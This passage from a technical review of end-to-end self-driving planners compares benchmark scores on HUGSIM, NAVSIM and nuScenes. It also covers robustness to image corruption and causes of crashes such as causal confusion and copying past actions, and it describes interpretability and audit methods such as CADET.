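| DrivoR | Only through the grades for its scorer | 78.0 | 29.1 | 20.0 | 14.1 | 35.3 | 32.5 |
| UniAD | Yes | 64.0 | 37.2 | 21.0 | 6.3 | 32.1 | 31.3 |
| LTF | Yes | 66.1 | 15.5 | 12.0 | 11.7 | 26.3 | 23.1 |
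| VAD | Yes | 42.0 | 8.5 | 7.7 | 6.3 | 16.1 | 14.0 |

DrivoR leads UniAD by 3.2 points, or by 1.3 if every scenario counts equally. *VLG-Drive* (2026) compares its own planner with LTF on each of 420 scenarios and finds a lead of 4.7 points, with a 95% interval from 1.1 to 8.4. With that much uncertainty, either of DrivoR's leads over UniAD could easily be chance.

DrivoR does better than UniAD on empty roads and in the extreme tier, but UniAD is 8.1 points ahead in the medium tier, where many of the inserted cars stand still or drive slowly. DrivoR's weakness there is more likely due to its camera input than to its lack of perception labels. It receives images from a single moment, so it can't measure how other cars move. WA-JEPA also had no perception labels, but it receives several past frames and scores 18.4 points more than UniAD in the same tier.

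DrivoR's advantage in the extreme tier may not reflect better driving. Most of the inserted cars there steer at the ego car, and some scenarios begin with vehicles passing through each other. Xiong and colleagues found that a car that accelerates straight ahead without reacting to anything scores 22.7 in this tier. This is higher than any planner they tested, including their own teacher, which has access to the true positions of all objects and scores 15.8.

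A planner without camera input also scores surprisingly high on HUGSIM. On the benchmark's nuScenes scenes, *Driving on Memory* reports 36.4 for DrivoR and 29.1 for a version without cameras. Ego status and the route command are therefore enough to reach most of DrivoR's score, which leaves only a narrow range for differences between planners. The same study found a much larger gap between DrivoR and the camera-less versions in RealEngine, a closed-loop simulation of 14 scenes in which the ego status after the first step comes from the planner's own driving instead of the human driver's.

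Scores from other versions of the simulator don't belong in the same ranking. Kirby and colleagues first tested DrivoR on 345 scenarios, after correcting errors in the simulator and rerunning all the planners. Look reports that UniAD's score ranges from 25.7 to 34.5 across published versions. The order of planners can also change. UniAD is well ahead of LTF in the table above, but LTF scores slightly higher in Xiong and colleagues' rerun, at 26.6 to 24.4.

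### New places and rendered images

HUGSIM takes its scenes from four datasets, so the results also show how planners cope with different places and cameras. Xiong and colleagues scored the car's actual motion instead of its planned paths. Their TerraTransfer++ student model uses cameras, while its teacher model receives ground-truth objects and lanes.

| Source of the scenes | UniAD | LTF | TerraTransfer++ student | Teacher, no images |
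|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | 25.9 | 40.4 | 63.6 | 64.7 |
| PandaSet | 29.5 | 31.1 | 56.5 | 55.4 |
| Waymo | 31.5 | 29.2 | 69.5 | 71.0 |
| KITTI-360 | 10.6 | 8.2 | 32.1 | 36.3 |

UniAD was trained on nuScenes recordings, yet it scores no better on nuScenes scenes than on those from PandaSet or Waymo. Scores from different sources aren't strictly comparable because map quality varies, but the teacher's scores allow a rough correction. The teacher uses no images, yet its score falls by 44% from nuScenes to KITTI-360, so the KITTI-360 scenes must be harder or their maps worse. LTF's score falls by 80%, and some of the additional loss probably comes from its camera images.

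Xiong and colleagues added 300,000 frames rendered from the test scenes to the student's training, so its high scores don't show that it can handle unfamiliar images. These frames cover 10% of the total route length. On nuScenes scenes, the student scored 57.4 without them and 63.6 with them. A version that received true objects instead of images, but was otherwise trained the same way, scored 64.5. Unfamiliar rendering and streets therefore account for most of the 7.1-point gap between this version and the student trained without the added frames.

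Xiong and colleagues also compared three ways to train a camera-based driver on the same 1.83 million frames, without any from the test scenes:

| What the network learns | HD-Score on nuScenes scenes |
|---|---|
| To imitate the human driver | 20.6 |
| To detect objects and lanes, which the teacher's planner then reads | 36.1 |
| To produce features that the teacher's planner can use directly | 57.4 |

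The second and third drivers share a decision-making network that learned to drive in simulation. It scored 21 points lower with boxes and lanes from a detector than with learned features. Xiong and colleagues explain that this teacher network trained on exact positions and is sensitive to noise in them. So relying entirely on perception outputs made this planner less robust in unfamiliar scenes. The third driver's training also used perception labels, so the result isn't evidence against them.

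The imitation result is harder to interpret. The imitation planner lost by a wide margin to one that uses imperfect bounding boxes as input, but the latter was trained on collisions and recoveries over billions of simulated kilometres, while the imitation planner learned only from human recordings. This difference in driving training may matter more here than how each planner learned perception.

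On navhard, the hardest NAVSIM set, the TerraTransfer++ student that outputs whole paths scores 59.4. *DriveZero* (2026) presents another planner trained without human demonstrations, and its version with additional simulated data, DriveZero-Scale, scores 57.1. In the second stage, however, DriveZero-Scale scores higher, with 69.1 against 66.5 for TerraTransfer++. Xiong and colleagues name recovery from a displaced position as one of their planner's weak points, so the planner with the best total score is not the best at recovering.

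### Hitting a car that the network has detected

A network with explicit perception outputs can detect a hazard and still drive into it. Ljungbergh, Tonderski and colleagues (2024) tested this in *NeuroNCAP* with UniAD and VAD, using scenarios modelled on the European New Car Assessment Programme's collision-avoidance tests. They rebuilt 14 recorded nuScenes drives as 3D scenes, removed the moving road users and put one of the vehicles on a collision course with the planner's car. The car would hit that vehicle after about four seconds if it kept its speed and steering.

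The vehicle stands in the lane, approaches head-on or crosses from the side. Braking or steering can avoid the first and last kinds of collision, but only steering can avoid the head-on one. Each scenario runs 100 times with small random changes. A run without a collision scores 5, and any other run scores

4 × max(0, 1 − vᵢ / vᵣ),

where vᵢ is the speed at impact and vᵣ the speed at impact if the planner had done nothing. Braking from 10 to 4 m/s before the impact therefore earns 2.4.

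Ljungbergh and colleagues found that UniAD and VAD "fail severely", although their perception outputs were accurate. Those outputs also helped check the simulator. Because both planners still detected vehicles in the rendered images, poor rendering was an unlikely cause of the crashes. Perception-free planners don't allow this check. When RAP performs poorly on HUGSIM, its developers have no detections to inspect to find out whether the rendered images caused the failure.

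*VaViM and VaVAM* (2025) describes a very simple alternative to UniAD's planner. A short program reads UniAD's detections and keeps the car at constant speed, braking only if a detected object is in the car's corridor and less than two seconds away. At 10 m/s, it would begin to brake 20 m before a standing car and could stop in time with a moderate deceleration of 2.5 m/s². According to *Look*, this rule scores above UniAD's own planner. UniAD's perception outputs thus contained enough information to do better, but the learned planner didn't make good use of it.

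None of this shows that perception-free planners handle such hazards well. In NeuroNCAP, VAD's collision rate was 12% lower than that of VaVAM, which gets its features from a network trained to generate driving video. The two planners differ in much more than their use of labels, though, and the simulator's hazards don't include pedestrians because it can only move rigid objects.

### Sixteen textbook planners on UniAD's perception

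A braking rule can't steer around obstacles, so Look wrote sixteen complete planners with methods from robotics textbooks and had them drive using UniAD's perception outputs. UniAD's unchanged network still ran in full on every image, and Look replaced only the final six points of the path. The new planners received UniAD's detected objects, forecasts of their motion, and a map of the drivable area, plus the route command and ego status, but no high-definition map.

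Each planner combines one of four methods for finding a route with one of four for turning it into a timed path. The simplest route is a reference line along the predicted road. A* searches a grid for the best-scoring route around obstacles, hybrid A* restricts the search to curves a car can follow, and RRT* grows a tree of random branches.

For the timed path, the lattice method samples many combinations of curve and speed and picks the collision-free one with the lowest penalty. The optimisation method adjusts steering and acceleration step by step, from several starting guesses. The distance-time search keeps the route fixed and varies only the speed. The dynamic window method tries the arcs the car could follow with the speeds and turning rates it can reach in the next half second.

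Look tuned the planners on nuScenes and then used them on HUGSIM without changes. UniAD's own planner scored 32.0 there.

| Route | Lattice | Optimisation | Distance-time search | Dynamic window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference line | 34.9 | 35.6 | 29.5 | 31.5 |
| A* | 35.9 | 33.8 | 26.2 | 35.7 |
| Hybrid A* | 35.1 | 41.8 | 30.7 | 33.9 |
| RRT* | 30.7 | 41.0 | 31.2 | 28.0 |

Nine of the sixteen beat the learned planner, six of them by more than two standard errors. Hybrid A* with optimisation gains 9.7 points (standard error 1.4) and would rank second in the standings above, between WA-JEPA and DrivoR.

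The gain depends strongly on the kind of car in the way:

| What the inserted car does | Gain ± standard error | Hybrid A* with optimisation | UniAD's planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stands still | 18.8 ± 4.2 | 45.4 | 26.6 |
| Comes towards the ego car | 17.8 ± 4.1 | 30.3 | 12.5 |
| Crosses the ego car's path | 15.1 ± 8.0 | 37.1 | 22.0 |
| Drives in the same direction | 10.8 ± 3.4 | 54.9 | 44.0 |
| Several cars of different kinds | 9.8 ± 5.4 | 30.9 | 21.1 |
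| No inserted car | 8.1 ± 3.0 | 67.4 | 59.3 |
| Steers at the ego car | −1.0 ± 2.8 | 12.9 | 13.9 |

In 80 scenarios with a stationary car, UniAD's planner hits it 31 times and the textbook planner 13 times. In the scene where the car is 20 m ahead, UniAD's planner drives into it after four seconds and scores 1. The textbook planner treats the detected car as an obstacle, passes it on the left and scores 99.

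The textbook planner's slower driving explains only part of the gain. Every run starts at 1 m/s, and after one second the textbook planner is driving at 2.2 m/s and UniAD's planner at 3.5 m/s. But the gain is only 4.0 points in scenarios where the textbook planner is much slower over the first four seconds, compared with 14.6 points where the two speeds are nearly equal.

UniAD's planner hits a car in 182 runs. In 31 of these, the textbook planner completes the route, and Look concludes that the learned planner was at fault. This is reasonable but slightly too strong, because once the two cars drive differently, their cameras show different views and the detections differ. The 31 runs show that UniAD's perception was good enough for a better path, but not that it was correct at the moment of each crash. In another 131 runs, both planners hit a car, and the fault could lie with either perception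 or planning. Look didn't run the textbook planners on the simulator's true object positions, which would help separate the two.

The textbook planner also has weaknesses that come from depending on perception outputs. UniAD's forecasts don't show another car turning towards the ego car, so the planner doesn't avoid it. UniAD's map often misses the branch that the route takes, and the textbook planner then leaves the route more often than the learned one. A planner that works from learned vectors might still respond to a branch missing from the map.

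The other two benchmarks in Look's study support the general result, with exceptions. On nuScenes, the lattice method on a reference line has an average L2 error of 0.735 m, compared with 0.947 m for UniAD's planner. Its collision rate is lower than UniAD's under a strict count (0.14% against 0.53%) but higher under UniAD's coarser count (0.75% against 0.28%). On nuPlan, a closed-loop benchmark with true object positions, the same method scores 79.3 on a set of hard scenes with reactive traffic. PDM-Closed, a well-known rule-based planner, scores 76.1 in the study's summary and 75.2 in its table.

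HUGSIM probably overstates somewhat how well the textbook planners perform, because it doesn't penalise driving in the oncoming lane, which is often the easiest way around a stationary car. Its scenarios are also variants of a limited set of scenes, so the standard errors understate the true uncertainty. UniAD dates from 2022, and a stronger learned planner might leave less room for improvement.

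### When the perception outputs are wrong but confident

A planner that does rely on perception outputs inherits their overconfidence. Ryu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SUPER-AD*, show planners heading off the road because the network's map gave non-drivable ground a high probability of being drivable. Their remedy is to pull uncertain probabilities towards one half. If p is the estimated probability that a patch of ground is drivable and H is the uncertainty of that estimate in bits, the patch receives the score

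S = p(1 − H) + 0.5H.

For p = 0.9, H is 0.47 and the score drops to 0.71. Each candidate path gets the score of its worst patch, so a path across doubtful ground ranks below one that stays on clear road. Ryu and colleagues report substantial gains on navhard. But the formula does little to correct a confident mistake, since a patch with p = 0.99 still scores 0.95 even if it is a ditch.

In poor visibility, it also helps to distinguish free ground from ground the sensors haven't covered. *UnsDrive* (Zeng, Song and colleagues, 2026) does this for lorries in simulated open-pit mines, with their dust, ramps and stockpiles. It divides space into small cubes and counts how many recent lidar frames each cube was visible in. A cube visible in two out of five frames gets a probability of 0.6 for "unknown", and the remaining 0.4 is shared among the predicted classes.

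Adding this representation raised the share of completed drives from 55.1% to 63.9%. A training penalty and a scorer that both discourage paths through unknown space raised it further, to 68.6%. These results are the best evidence among these studies that an explicit output can improve driving where sensor visibility is limited. But Zeng and colleagues' baseline already used features from a perception network, and the new representation added occupancy features as well as the "unknown" category. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how a perception-free planner would perform.

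### Noise, fog and blur

*Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (Fang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) measured how much image corruption harms planners on nuScenes, with each corruption applied at the highest of five levels. Each cell gives the average L2 error and the collision rate. The last column combines motion blur with errors of 1 m in the car's measured position and 2° in its heading.

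| Planner | Clean | Noise | Fog | Snow | Brightness | Blur and position errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ST-P3 | 3.28 m, 1.61% | 5.29 m, 5.13% | 5.77 m, 5.38% | 7.69 m, 6.58% | 4.06 m, 2.42% | 3.94 m, 3.08% |
| UniAD | 0.94 m, 0.29% | 1.38 m, 0.95% | 1.03 m, 0.32% | 1.18 m, 0.97% | 0.98 m, 0.33% | 1.68 m, 1.30% |
| DistillDrive | 0.58 m, 0.07% | 0.80 m, 0.31% | 0.63 m, 0.12% | 0.97 m, 0.44% | 0.60 m, 0.12% | 1.14 m, 0.77% |
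| DiffusionDrive | 0.57 m, 0.08% | 0.77 m, 0.29% | 0.62 m, 0.12% | 1.03 m, 0.40% | 0.75 m, 0.20% | 1.00 m, 0.26% |
| CoIRL-AD | 0.63 m, 0.18% | 0.65 m, 0.25% | 0.64 m, 0.36% | 0.64 m, 0.53% | 0.66 m, 0.26% | 0.63 m, 0.19% |

(The study's sixth planner, SparseDrive, is missing here because its clean and noisy scores follow a different convention from the rest.)

UniAD and DiffusionDrive were both trained with perception labels, but both have more than three times as many collisions under heavy noise as without it, so training with labels isn't enough to make a planner robust to noisy images.

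CoIRL-AD's collision rate triples in snow, although its L2 error never rises by more than 3 cm. Its path may stay close to the human driver's when the images are degraded because it depends mostly on ego status, as VAD's did when Li and colleagues gave it blank images. If so, the small L2 error reflects how little the planner uses the images rather than how robust it is.

The fog results need similar caution. Fang and colleagues used software that adds fog to finished photographs, so the fog doesn't thicken with distance as it does on a real road. The human driver in the recording also had a clear view and drove at normal speed. A planner that slowed down in the fog, as it should, would therefore get a larger L2 error.

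Fang and colleagues then let the planners adapt while driving, by adjusting about 0.01% of their parameters after each frame. One signal for the adjustment is the uncertainty of the network's perception outputs. For an output with probability q, it is

−q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q).

If fog lowers a detection's probability from 0.95 to 0.6, its entropy rises from 0.20 to 0.67 nats, and the adjustment is meant to lower it again. The other signal compares the car's present position with the one the planner predicted a moment earlier.

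For UniAD under heavy noise, the position and perception signals together undid 29.5% of the increase in L2 error and 34.8% of the increase in collisions. The position signal alone undid 20.2% of the increase in L2 error but made collisions slightly worse. The perception signal alone hardly changed the L2 error but undid 18.9% of the increase in collisions. A perception-free planner could use the position signal but couldn't calculate the perception signal, because it has no perception outputs. This may be a disadvantage in bad weather, though the evidence is from one planner, and a perception-free planner might have some other measure of uncertainty, such as disagreement among its candidate paths.

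*RoCA* (2025) tests a small version of SparseDrive, another planner with perception labels, in low light and with motion blur. Blur did more harm, with an L2 error of 0.73 m and a collision rate of 0.37%, compared with 0.58 m and 0.15% in low light. Further training on blurred images lowered the collision rate under blur to 0.12%, but further training on dark images raised the low-light rate to 0.23%, an increase of about five cases.

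### Dirty, displaced and missing cameras

*PriorEye* (2026) repeats the navhard test with photographed fingerprints, handprints and other dirt overlaid on the front camera's image. Its planner also retrieves stored images of the surroundings, which dirt on the lens can't affect, and it loses less of its score than the same kind of planner without stored images. These images can compensate for a poor view of the road layout, but they can't show a pedestrian who is crossing now.

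The closest test to displacing the cameras is in *FlowAD* (2026), which changes the calibration values supplied to the planner by up to 5%. With a 5% error in focal length, such as 1,050 pixels instead of the real 1,000, the software would place a point on the road 20 m ahead at 21 m. FlowAD degrades less than SparseDrive, but both networks detect objects, so this again compares two planners with perception outputs.

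A new camera arrangement is a larger change than a calibration error. *PRIX* (2025) reports that its camera-only planner performs well in bad weather and with partly missing data, but would need retraining for each new arrangement. The planner's features still depend on the cameras it learned from, even though it trains with detection and segmentation labels.

None of these studies trains one planner with and without perception labels and then degrades its cameras, so they do not show whether training with those labels makes a planner more or less robust to degraded sensors. They also do not test how such a pair would respond to glare from a low sun, the loss of a single camera during a drive, or an image manipulated to mislead the network. Researchers could fill part of this gap without new training by applying the same corruptions to the navtest images on which Zhang and colleagues' two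 TransFusers already have scores.

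## How the kinds of failure change

A crash count doesn't show why a planner crashed. Engineers can look for the error in the planner's perception outputs, but if it has none, they need other evidence.

### Errors that a person can find in the outputs

Suppose the planner's car is 20 m from a standing car and approaching at a steady 5 m/s, so it will reach the standing car in four seconds. If perception misses the standing car, there is no box, and the planner continues as if the lane were empty. If perception outputs a speed of 5 m/s instead of zero, the forecast puts the standing car 40 m from the planner's car's current position after four seconds, and the planner has no reason to brake. A subtler error is a lost track, where the software briefly fails to link an object's boxes from successive frames. It uses these links to measure how the object moves, so it then has to estimate the speed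 from scratch, and the planner may brake, release the brake and then brake again too late.

When perception assigns the wrong class to an object, the box is in the right place but the planner applies the wrong rule. For example, if perception labels a car waiting at a red light as a barrier, the planner might assume it will stay there and try to overtake it. A false object causes the opposite mistake to a missed one. If perception detects a car in an empty lane, the planner brakes hard in front of any traffic behind.

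An engineer can find all of these errors by watching the video with the boxes drawn on it. The same check can show that perception was not at fault. In one of Look's simulations, UniAD's planner ran into the back of a car driving ahead at 2 m/s, while a textbook planner using UniAD's perception outputs followed the car safely. This is a sixth kind of failure, a wrong plan despite usable outputs, and engineers can recognise it only because they can rule out the other five.

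### Four explanations for one crash

Suppose that, in the same situation, a car with a planner built like DrivoR (an encoder, a path decoder and a scorer) drives straight on and hits the standing car after four seconds.

The encoder may have dropped the car from its representation when it condensed the images, leaving scene tokens nearly the same as for an empty lane. It may also have encoded the car wrongly, for instance as a moving one. Or the tokens may have changed, but the decoder had never learned to plan differently in response. The car may also have shifted the plan towards braking, but another cue outweighed it, such as several seconds of steady driving in the ego status. Finally, the decoder may have proposed a path around the car, but the scorer ranked it below the path straight ahead.

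The driving record contains the same images, speed, planned path and impact in all four cases, but each fault needs a different repair: finer tokens for the first, more recordings with stationary cars for the second, less reliance on ego status for the third, and a better scorer for the fourth. An engineer who guesses wrong may retrain the network and get the same crash again. UniAD's learned planner can also ignore or outweigh what the network has encoded, but a missing box would at least suggest the first fault.

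A ranking fault is the easiest to recognise, because engineers only have to store the candidate paths and their scores. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) compared the candidates of SMTS, their own planner, which uses a single front camera. SMTS outputs no boxes or maps, although it learned to predict depth as an auxiliary task. It proposes 50 paths for each scene in Waymo's end-to-end dataset. When Gagvani and colleagues ranked these by distance from the human driver's path, the selected path had an average rank of 16.7, whereas a random choice would average 25.5. Many of the 50 paths are probably almost identical, so a path with a poor rank may be only slightly farther from the human's path than the best candidate. But in one example, SMTS accelerated from a turning lane towards a red light, although one of its candidates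 would have kept the car stationary. A small correction network picked that candidate.

Jain, Mahindrakar and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Steering*, found a similar weakness in Drive-JEPA. They left the planner unchanged, added 256 fixed paths to its 32 candidates and trained a new scorer. The navhard score rose from 41.2 to 50.7. In the second stage, which uses displaced views, the share of frames with a collision or another serious violation fell from 28.6% to 18.0%. Some of this gain may come from the added paths, which would mean the original planner sometimes proposed no good path.

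To find out whether a planner encoded a car, one needs two images of the same scene, one with the car and one without. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SparseWAM*, made such pairs with an image editor to test 16 scene tokens that had learned from driven paths and simulator grades. They removed the car ahead in 400 images, inserted a pedestrian on an empty road in another 400, and changed 400 each to night and to rain. For every pair, they calculated

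S = ‖z′ − z‖ / ‖z‖,

where z contains all the token values before the edit and z′ those after it. The object edits changed the tokens by 0.74 on average and the night and rain edits by 0.52, a ratio of 1.41. For the thousands of patch vectors of an unadapted DINOv2, the ratio was 0.43.

That contrast arises partly because removing a car alters only some of the patches, while nightfall alters them all. The value of 0.74 is still good evidence that the 16 tokens usually reflect a car or pedestrian ahead. The evidence would be stronger if Yang and colleagues had also removed an irrelevant object of the same size, such as a tree. The test examines only the tokens, so it can't show whether the planner uses the information in them.

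### Changing one thing at a time

Correlations in recordings can't show what a driver or a planner responds to. Suppose mailboxes often stand near pedestrian crossings. Human drivers brake in 90 of 100 recorded scenes with a mailbox and in 30 of 100 without one, so a network can reduce its training error by braking for mailboxes. But without the mailboxes, the drivers would still brake in the same 90 scenes, because they were braking for the crossings.

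Causal inference has a notation for this difference. P(brake | mailbox) is the share of braking in scenes that happen to have a mailbox, which is 0.9. P(brake | do(mailbox)) is the share after somebody puts a mailbox in every scene, which is (90 + 30) / 200, or 0.6. Removing every mailbox would also give 0.6.

One can test a planner f in the same way. The reliance on element i in a scene x is the distance between two planned paths:

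rᵢ = ‖f(x) − f(x without i)‖.

Reliance is spurious when rᵢ is large for an element that can't affect what the ego vehicle should do. If rᵢ is near zero for the stationary car, the planner either didn't encode that car or didn't use the encoding, which is a different problem from spurious reliance.

Gagvani and colleagues applied this test to SMTS by editing the image while keeping the car's past motion and the route command fixed. When they turned a green light red, the planned path changed from driving on to a full stop, and adding a stop sign shortened the path. They then ran each of 9,000 images with three route commands and two past motions. The image alone explained 14.3% of the variation in the planner's internal features, and its combinations with the other inputs explained another 18.5%. The route command and past motion explained the remaining two thirds. These shares depend on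 which two past motions they chose, because very different motions explain more variation than similar ones.

Amplifying individual features that had responded to a red light, a stop sign or a pedestrian changed braking in the expected direction in 61% of cases, not far above the 50% expected by chance. Some features that respond to a reason to stop evidently have little effect on braking.

A model can rely strongly on the right information without driving better. Jain and colleagues gave a learned scorer a list of facts about the scene, such as the state of the traffic light and the distance to the car ahead. Removing the facts changed its choice in more than a third of navhard frames, so it did use them. Yet it scored 35.5 with the facts and 36.7 without them, a difference that could be due to chance.

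### Causal confusion

Imitation learning favours any cue that predicts the expert's action, whether or not the cue caused it. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. If the camera image includes the dashboard, a network can learn to brake whenever the light is on, and it will match the recordings almost perfectly. On the road, the light comes on only after the network has braked, so the network never starts to brake. If the dashboard were covered during training, the network would have to learn to brake in response to a pedestrian in front of the car.

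Their experiments added an equivalent of that light to simple control tasks and Atari games. In Pong, a number in the corner of the screen showed the previous action. Networks trained with the number were better at predicting the expert's actions in held-out recordings than networks trained without it, but they played worse. Across the tasks, networks that received the previous action either needed many more demonstrations to do as well as those that didn't, or never did as well.

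They also cite another group's driving experiment in Grand Theft Auto V. The network that received the car's past positions did better in open-loop tests on held-out recordings. When it controlled the car, however, it drove only about half as far as the network without them and needed 2.94 interventions instead of 1.30.

Recent papers still treat causal confusion as unsolved. According to *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026), each variant has needed its own fix, and nobody has shown that a fix for one variant works for another. The general remedy is to ask an expert what to do in the situations the network's driving leads to, which is expensive. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) adds that planners built on language models may get some of their better scores from shortcuts in the language.

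*LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025) describes how automatic experts in CARLA create the problem by knowing where every road user is, including those that the student's sensors can't detect. If the expert brakes for a pedestrian hidden behind a van, the student sees only the van and may learn to brake for vans. *LEAD* therefore restricts what the expert knows.

### Copying past actions

Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, traced many cases of causal confusion to one cue, the expert's previous action. Suppose a recording has 60 frames of waiting at a red light, followed by 60 frames of driving. A network that always repeats the previous action is right in 118 of the 119 frames after the first, and wrong only when the light turns green. On the road, the same network would never set off again after stopping. The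 network doesn't need the previous action as an input, since it can often infer that action from two successive images.

To detect copying, Wen and colleagues trained a second network to predict each action from the nine before it. The imitating network's actions were easier to predict than the expert's on all six simulated robot tasks. The prediction error was about 8 times smaller on Hopper and 38 times smaller on Humanoid. The more predictable the imitator was relative to the expert, the worse it tended to do at its task. This test needs only a record of actions, so an assessor could run it on any planner's logs. It would show a general tendency to copy, but not the cause of a particular crash.

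A planner trained by imitation can be too passive or too persistent. *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (2019) calls the first the inertia problem. The planner learns to associate low speed with not accelerating, so it stops too often and struggles to restart. *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (2022) gives an example of the second, in which a car keeps moving towards a pedestrian and brakes late or not at all, although its error on held-out recordings is low. A planner could hit the standing car in the same way.

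Heavy reliance on ego status, as in the nuScenes experiments, is closely related. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) attributes it to designs that mix ego status with the scene features before planning, and reports that separating the two reduces the reliance considerably. Pure copying is much less successful in closed-loop tests. Zhai and colleagues' network without images fails on Bench2Drive. *Driving on Memory* explains that straight driving makes up less of the data there than on nuScenes.

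### Steering towards the target point

In CARLA, many planners receive the route as a series of target points in the centre of the lane, about 30 m apart. In *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models*, Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger (2023) trained one version of TransFuser with the next target point and another with only a command such as "turn right". The version with target points completed 84% of its routes on average, and the version with commands completed 56%.

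When researchers forced the car out of its lane, the planned path led straight to the nearest target point, because the expert's path had always passed through these points. This helps when the point is close, since it brings the car back to the centre of the lane. But when the next point lies beyond a bend, the car cuts the corner and drives into the oncoming lane.

In one such case, TransFuser's auxiliary perception head drew the road quite accurately, so the network had encoded the bend, but the target point outweighed it. An engineer who inspected only that head's output would have found nothing wrong. Jaeger and colleagues suspected that the planner lost the road's layout because TransFuser averages its grid of features into a single vector. They replaced the averaging with attention, which keeps track of positions. Route completion rose to 93%, and collisions with fixed objects fell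 from 1.04 to 0.55 per kilometre. Adding shifted and rotated views to the training data reduced these collisions to 0.10 per kilometre.

Nguyen and colleagues have since redesigned the route input of their CARLA planner, partly because a single target point gives too little information about manoeuvres across several lanes. Planners on nuScenes, NAVSIM and Waymo's dataset usually receive a simple command rather than a point to steer towards, but they can still depend heavily on it. In SMTS, the command alone explained 26.1% of the variation in internal features.

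### CADET: influence compared with physical relevance

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CADET*, offer a way to look for spurious reliance in a finished planner. It requires no retraining, whereas Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *CausalVAD*, change how the planner learns. CADET works on planners that represent each detected road user by its own vector, such as SparseDrive. It deletes one vector at a time, plans again, and measures the change rᵢ in the path. The influence score compares this change with the largest one in the same frame:

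Iᵢ = rᵢ / maxⱼ rⱼ.

The second score estimates whether the object could physically affect what the car should do:

ρᵢ = cᵢ × max(πᵢ, τᵢ) × ωᵢ.

Here c is the detector's confidence and π is the overlap between the object, including its forecast motion, and the corridor the car can drive in. τ rises from 0 to 1 as a collision gets closer in time, and ω is a weight for the class, which is higher for pedestrians and cyclists. CADET then combines the two scores:

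PCRᵢ = Iᵢ × (1 − ρᵢ) × (1 + λσᵢ).

PCR stands for physics-grounded causal reliance. The last factor raises the score of objects whose influence varies between scenes, such as sunny and rainy ones. σ measures this variation, and λ sets its weight. An audit of single frames can't estimate σ, so in that case the factor is 1. CADET sets the PCR to zero if ρ is 0.6 or more. It flags any object whose PCR exceeds 0.5.

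For the standing car, c might be 0.9 and π is 1. With a class weight of 1, ρ is 0.9, so CADET does not flag the car, however strongly the plan depends on it. A mailbox beside the road has π = 0 and τ = 0, so ρ = 0. If deleting the mailbox changes the plan 80% as much as deleting the car does, its PCR is 0.8 and CADET flags it.

Guo and colleagues tested the method on 400 artificial scenes, using a simple planner that they had programmed to brake for mailboxes, and for billboards in sunny weather. Applying the formula to their average scores gives:

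| Object | Influence | Relevance | Influence × (1 − relevance) | Above 0.5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle in the lane or cutting in | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.17 | No |
| Pedestrian | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.13 | No |
| Tree | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | No |
| Mailbox | 0.84 | 0.06 | 0.79 | Yes |
| Billboard | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.25 | Not on average |

The billboard's influence is concentrated in the sunny third of the scenes, so its score there could be close to 0.75. Overall, 95% of the objects CADET flagged were cases of spurious reliance, and CADET found 89% of all such cases. When Guo and colleagues used influence alone, only 34% of flags were correct, because influence is also high for real hazards. When they used relevance alone, 19% were correct, because this flags every tree. These results show that the formula works in a world where irrelevant objects fit its definition of irrelevance.

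The audit of SparseDrive covered 4,016 detected objects in 81 nuScenes frames. Deleting a relevant object changed the plan by 4.6% on average and deleting an irrelevant one by 0.5%, a ratio of about 9.5. SparseDrive therefore responds mostly to relevant objects. But the most influential irrelevant object in each frame changed the plan by 4.8% on average, as much as a typical relevant object. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the exceptions because it compares the largest of many values with an average. The influence score has a related weakness, because the top object in every frame gets a 1 even if deleting it hardly changes the plan.

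Guo and colleagues also tested SparseDrive's planning without the flagged objects. Its average L2 error rose from 0.89 to 0.96 m and its collision rate from 0 to 0.08%. They conclude that L2 error barely reflects spurious reliance. The results could also mean that some of the flagged objects were useful. A row of parked cars, for example, can show where the road goes even if none of them is in the way.

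The relevance score is the most questionable part of the method. The police officer from the earlier example stands still at the edge of the junction, outside the car's corridor, so π, τ and ρ are all zero, and CADET could flag a planner for obeying the officer. Relevance can also be too low when the detector is unsure. If it outputs the standing car with a confidence of only 0.3, ρ is also 0.3, and if the standing car is the most influential object in the frame, its PCR is 0.7. CADET would then flag a real obstacle in the middle of the lane, and planning without the flagged objects would ignore that obstacle.

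### Auditing a planner that has no boxes

CADET needs a planner whose perception outputs a separate vector for each object, which CADET can delete, and the object's box, speed, class and confidence, which CADET uses to calculate relevance. DrivoR and SSR provide neither. Their scene tokens mix the standing car with everything around it, so deleting a token would remove parts of many objects at once.

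The boxes are easier to replace, because an auditor can take them from a dataset's annotations or a separate detector instead of the planner. Annotations would even improve the audit of SparseDrive, since CADET can't examine an object that the planner's own detector has missed.

An auditor can measure an object's influence on the plan by deleting it from the image. *What Do They See?* (2026) does this for nuScenes scenes, with one edited image per object. The editing software fills the gap with realistic background, because a black or blurred patch would be unfamiliar to the network and could itself change the plan. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) tracks an object through several frames before removing it, and used human judges to choose the best removal method. Both papers test planners built on vision-language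 models, but the procedure needs only images and a planned path, so it also suits perception-free planners.

Image edits test more of the planner than CADET does, because the encoder has to process the changed image, so they can help explain the crash with the standing car. If removing the car from the image hardly changes the scene tokens, the encoder had not encoded it. If the tokens change but the candidate paths and their scores don't, the rest of the planner did not use it. To test whether another cue outweighed the car, the auditor can change that cue, such as the past speed, and check whether the planner then responds to the car.

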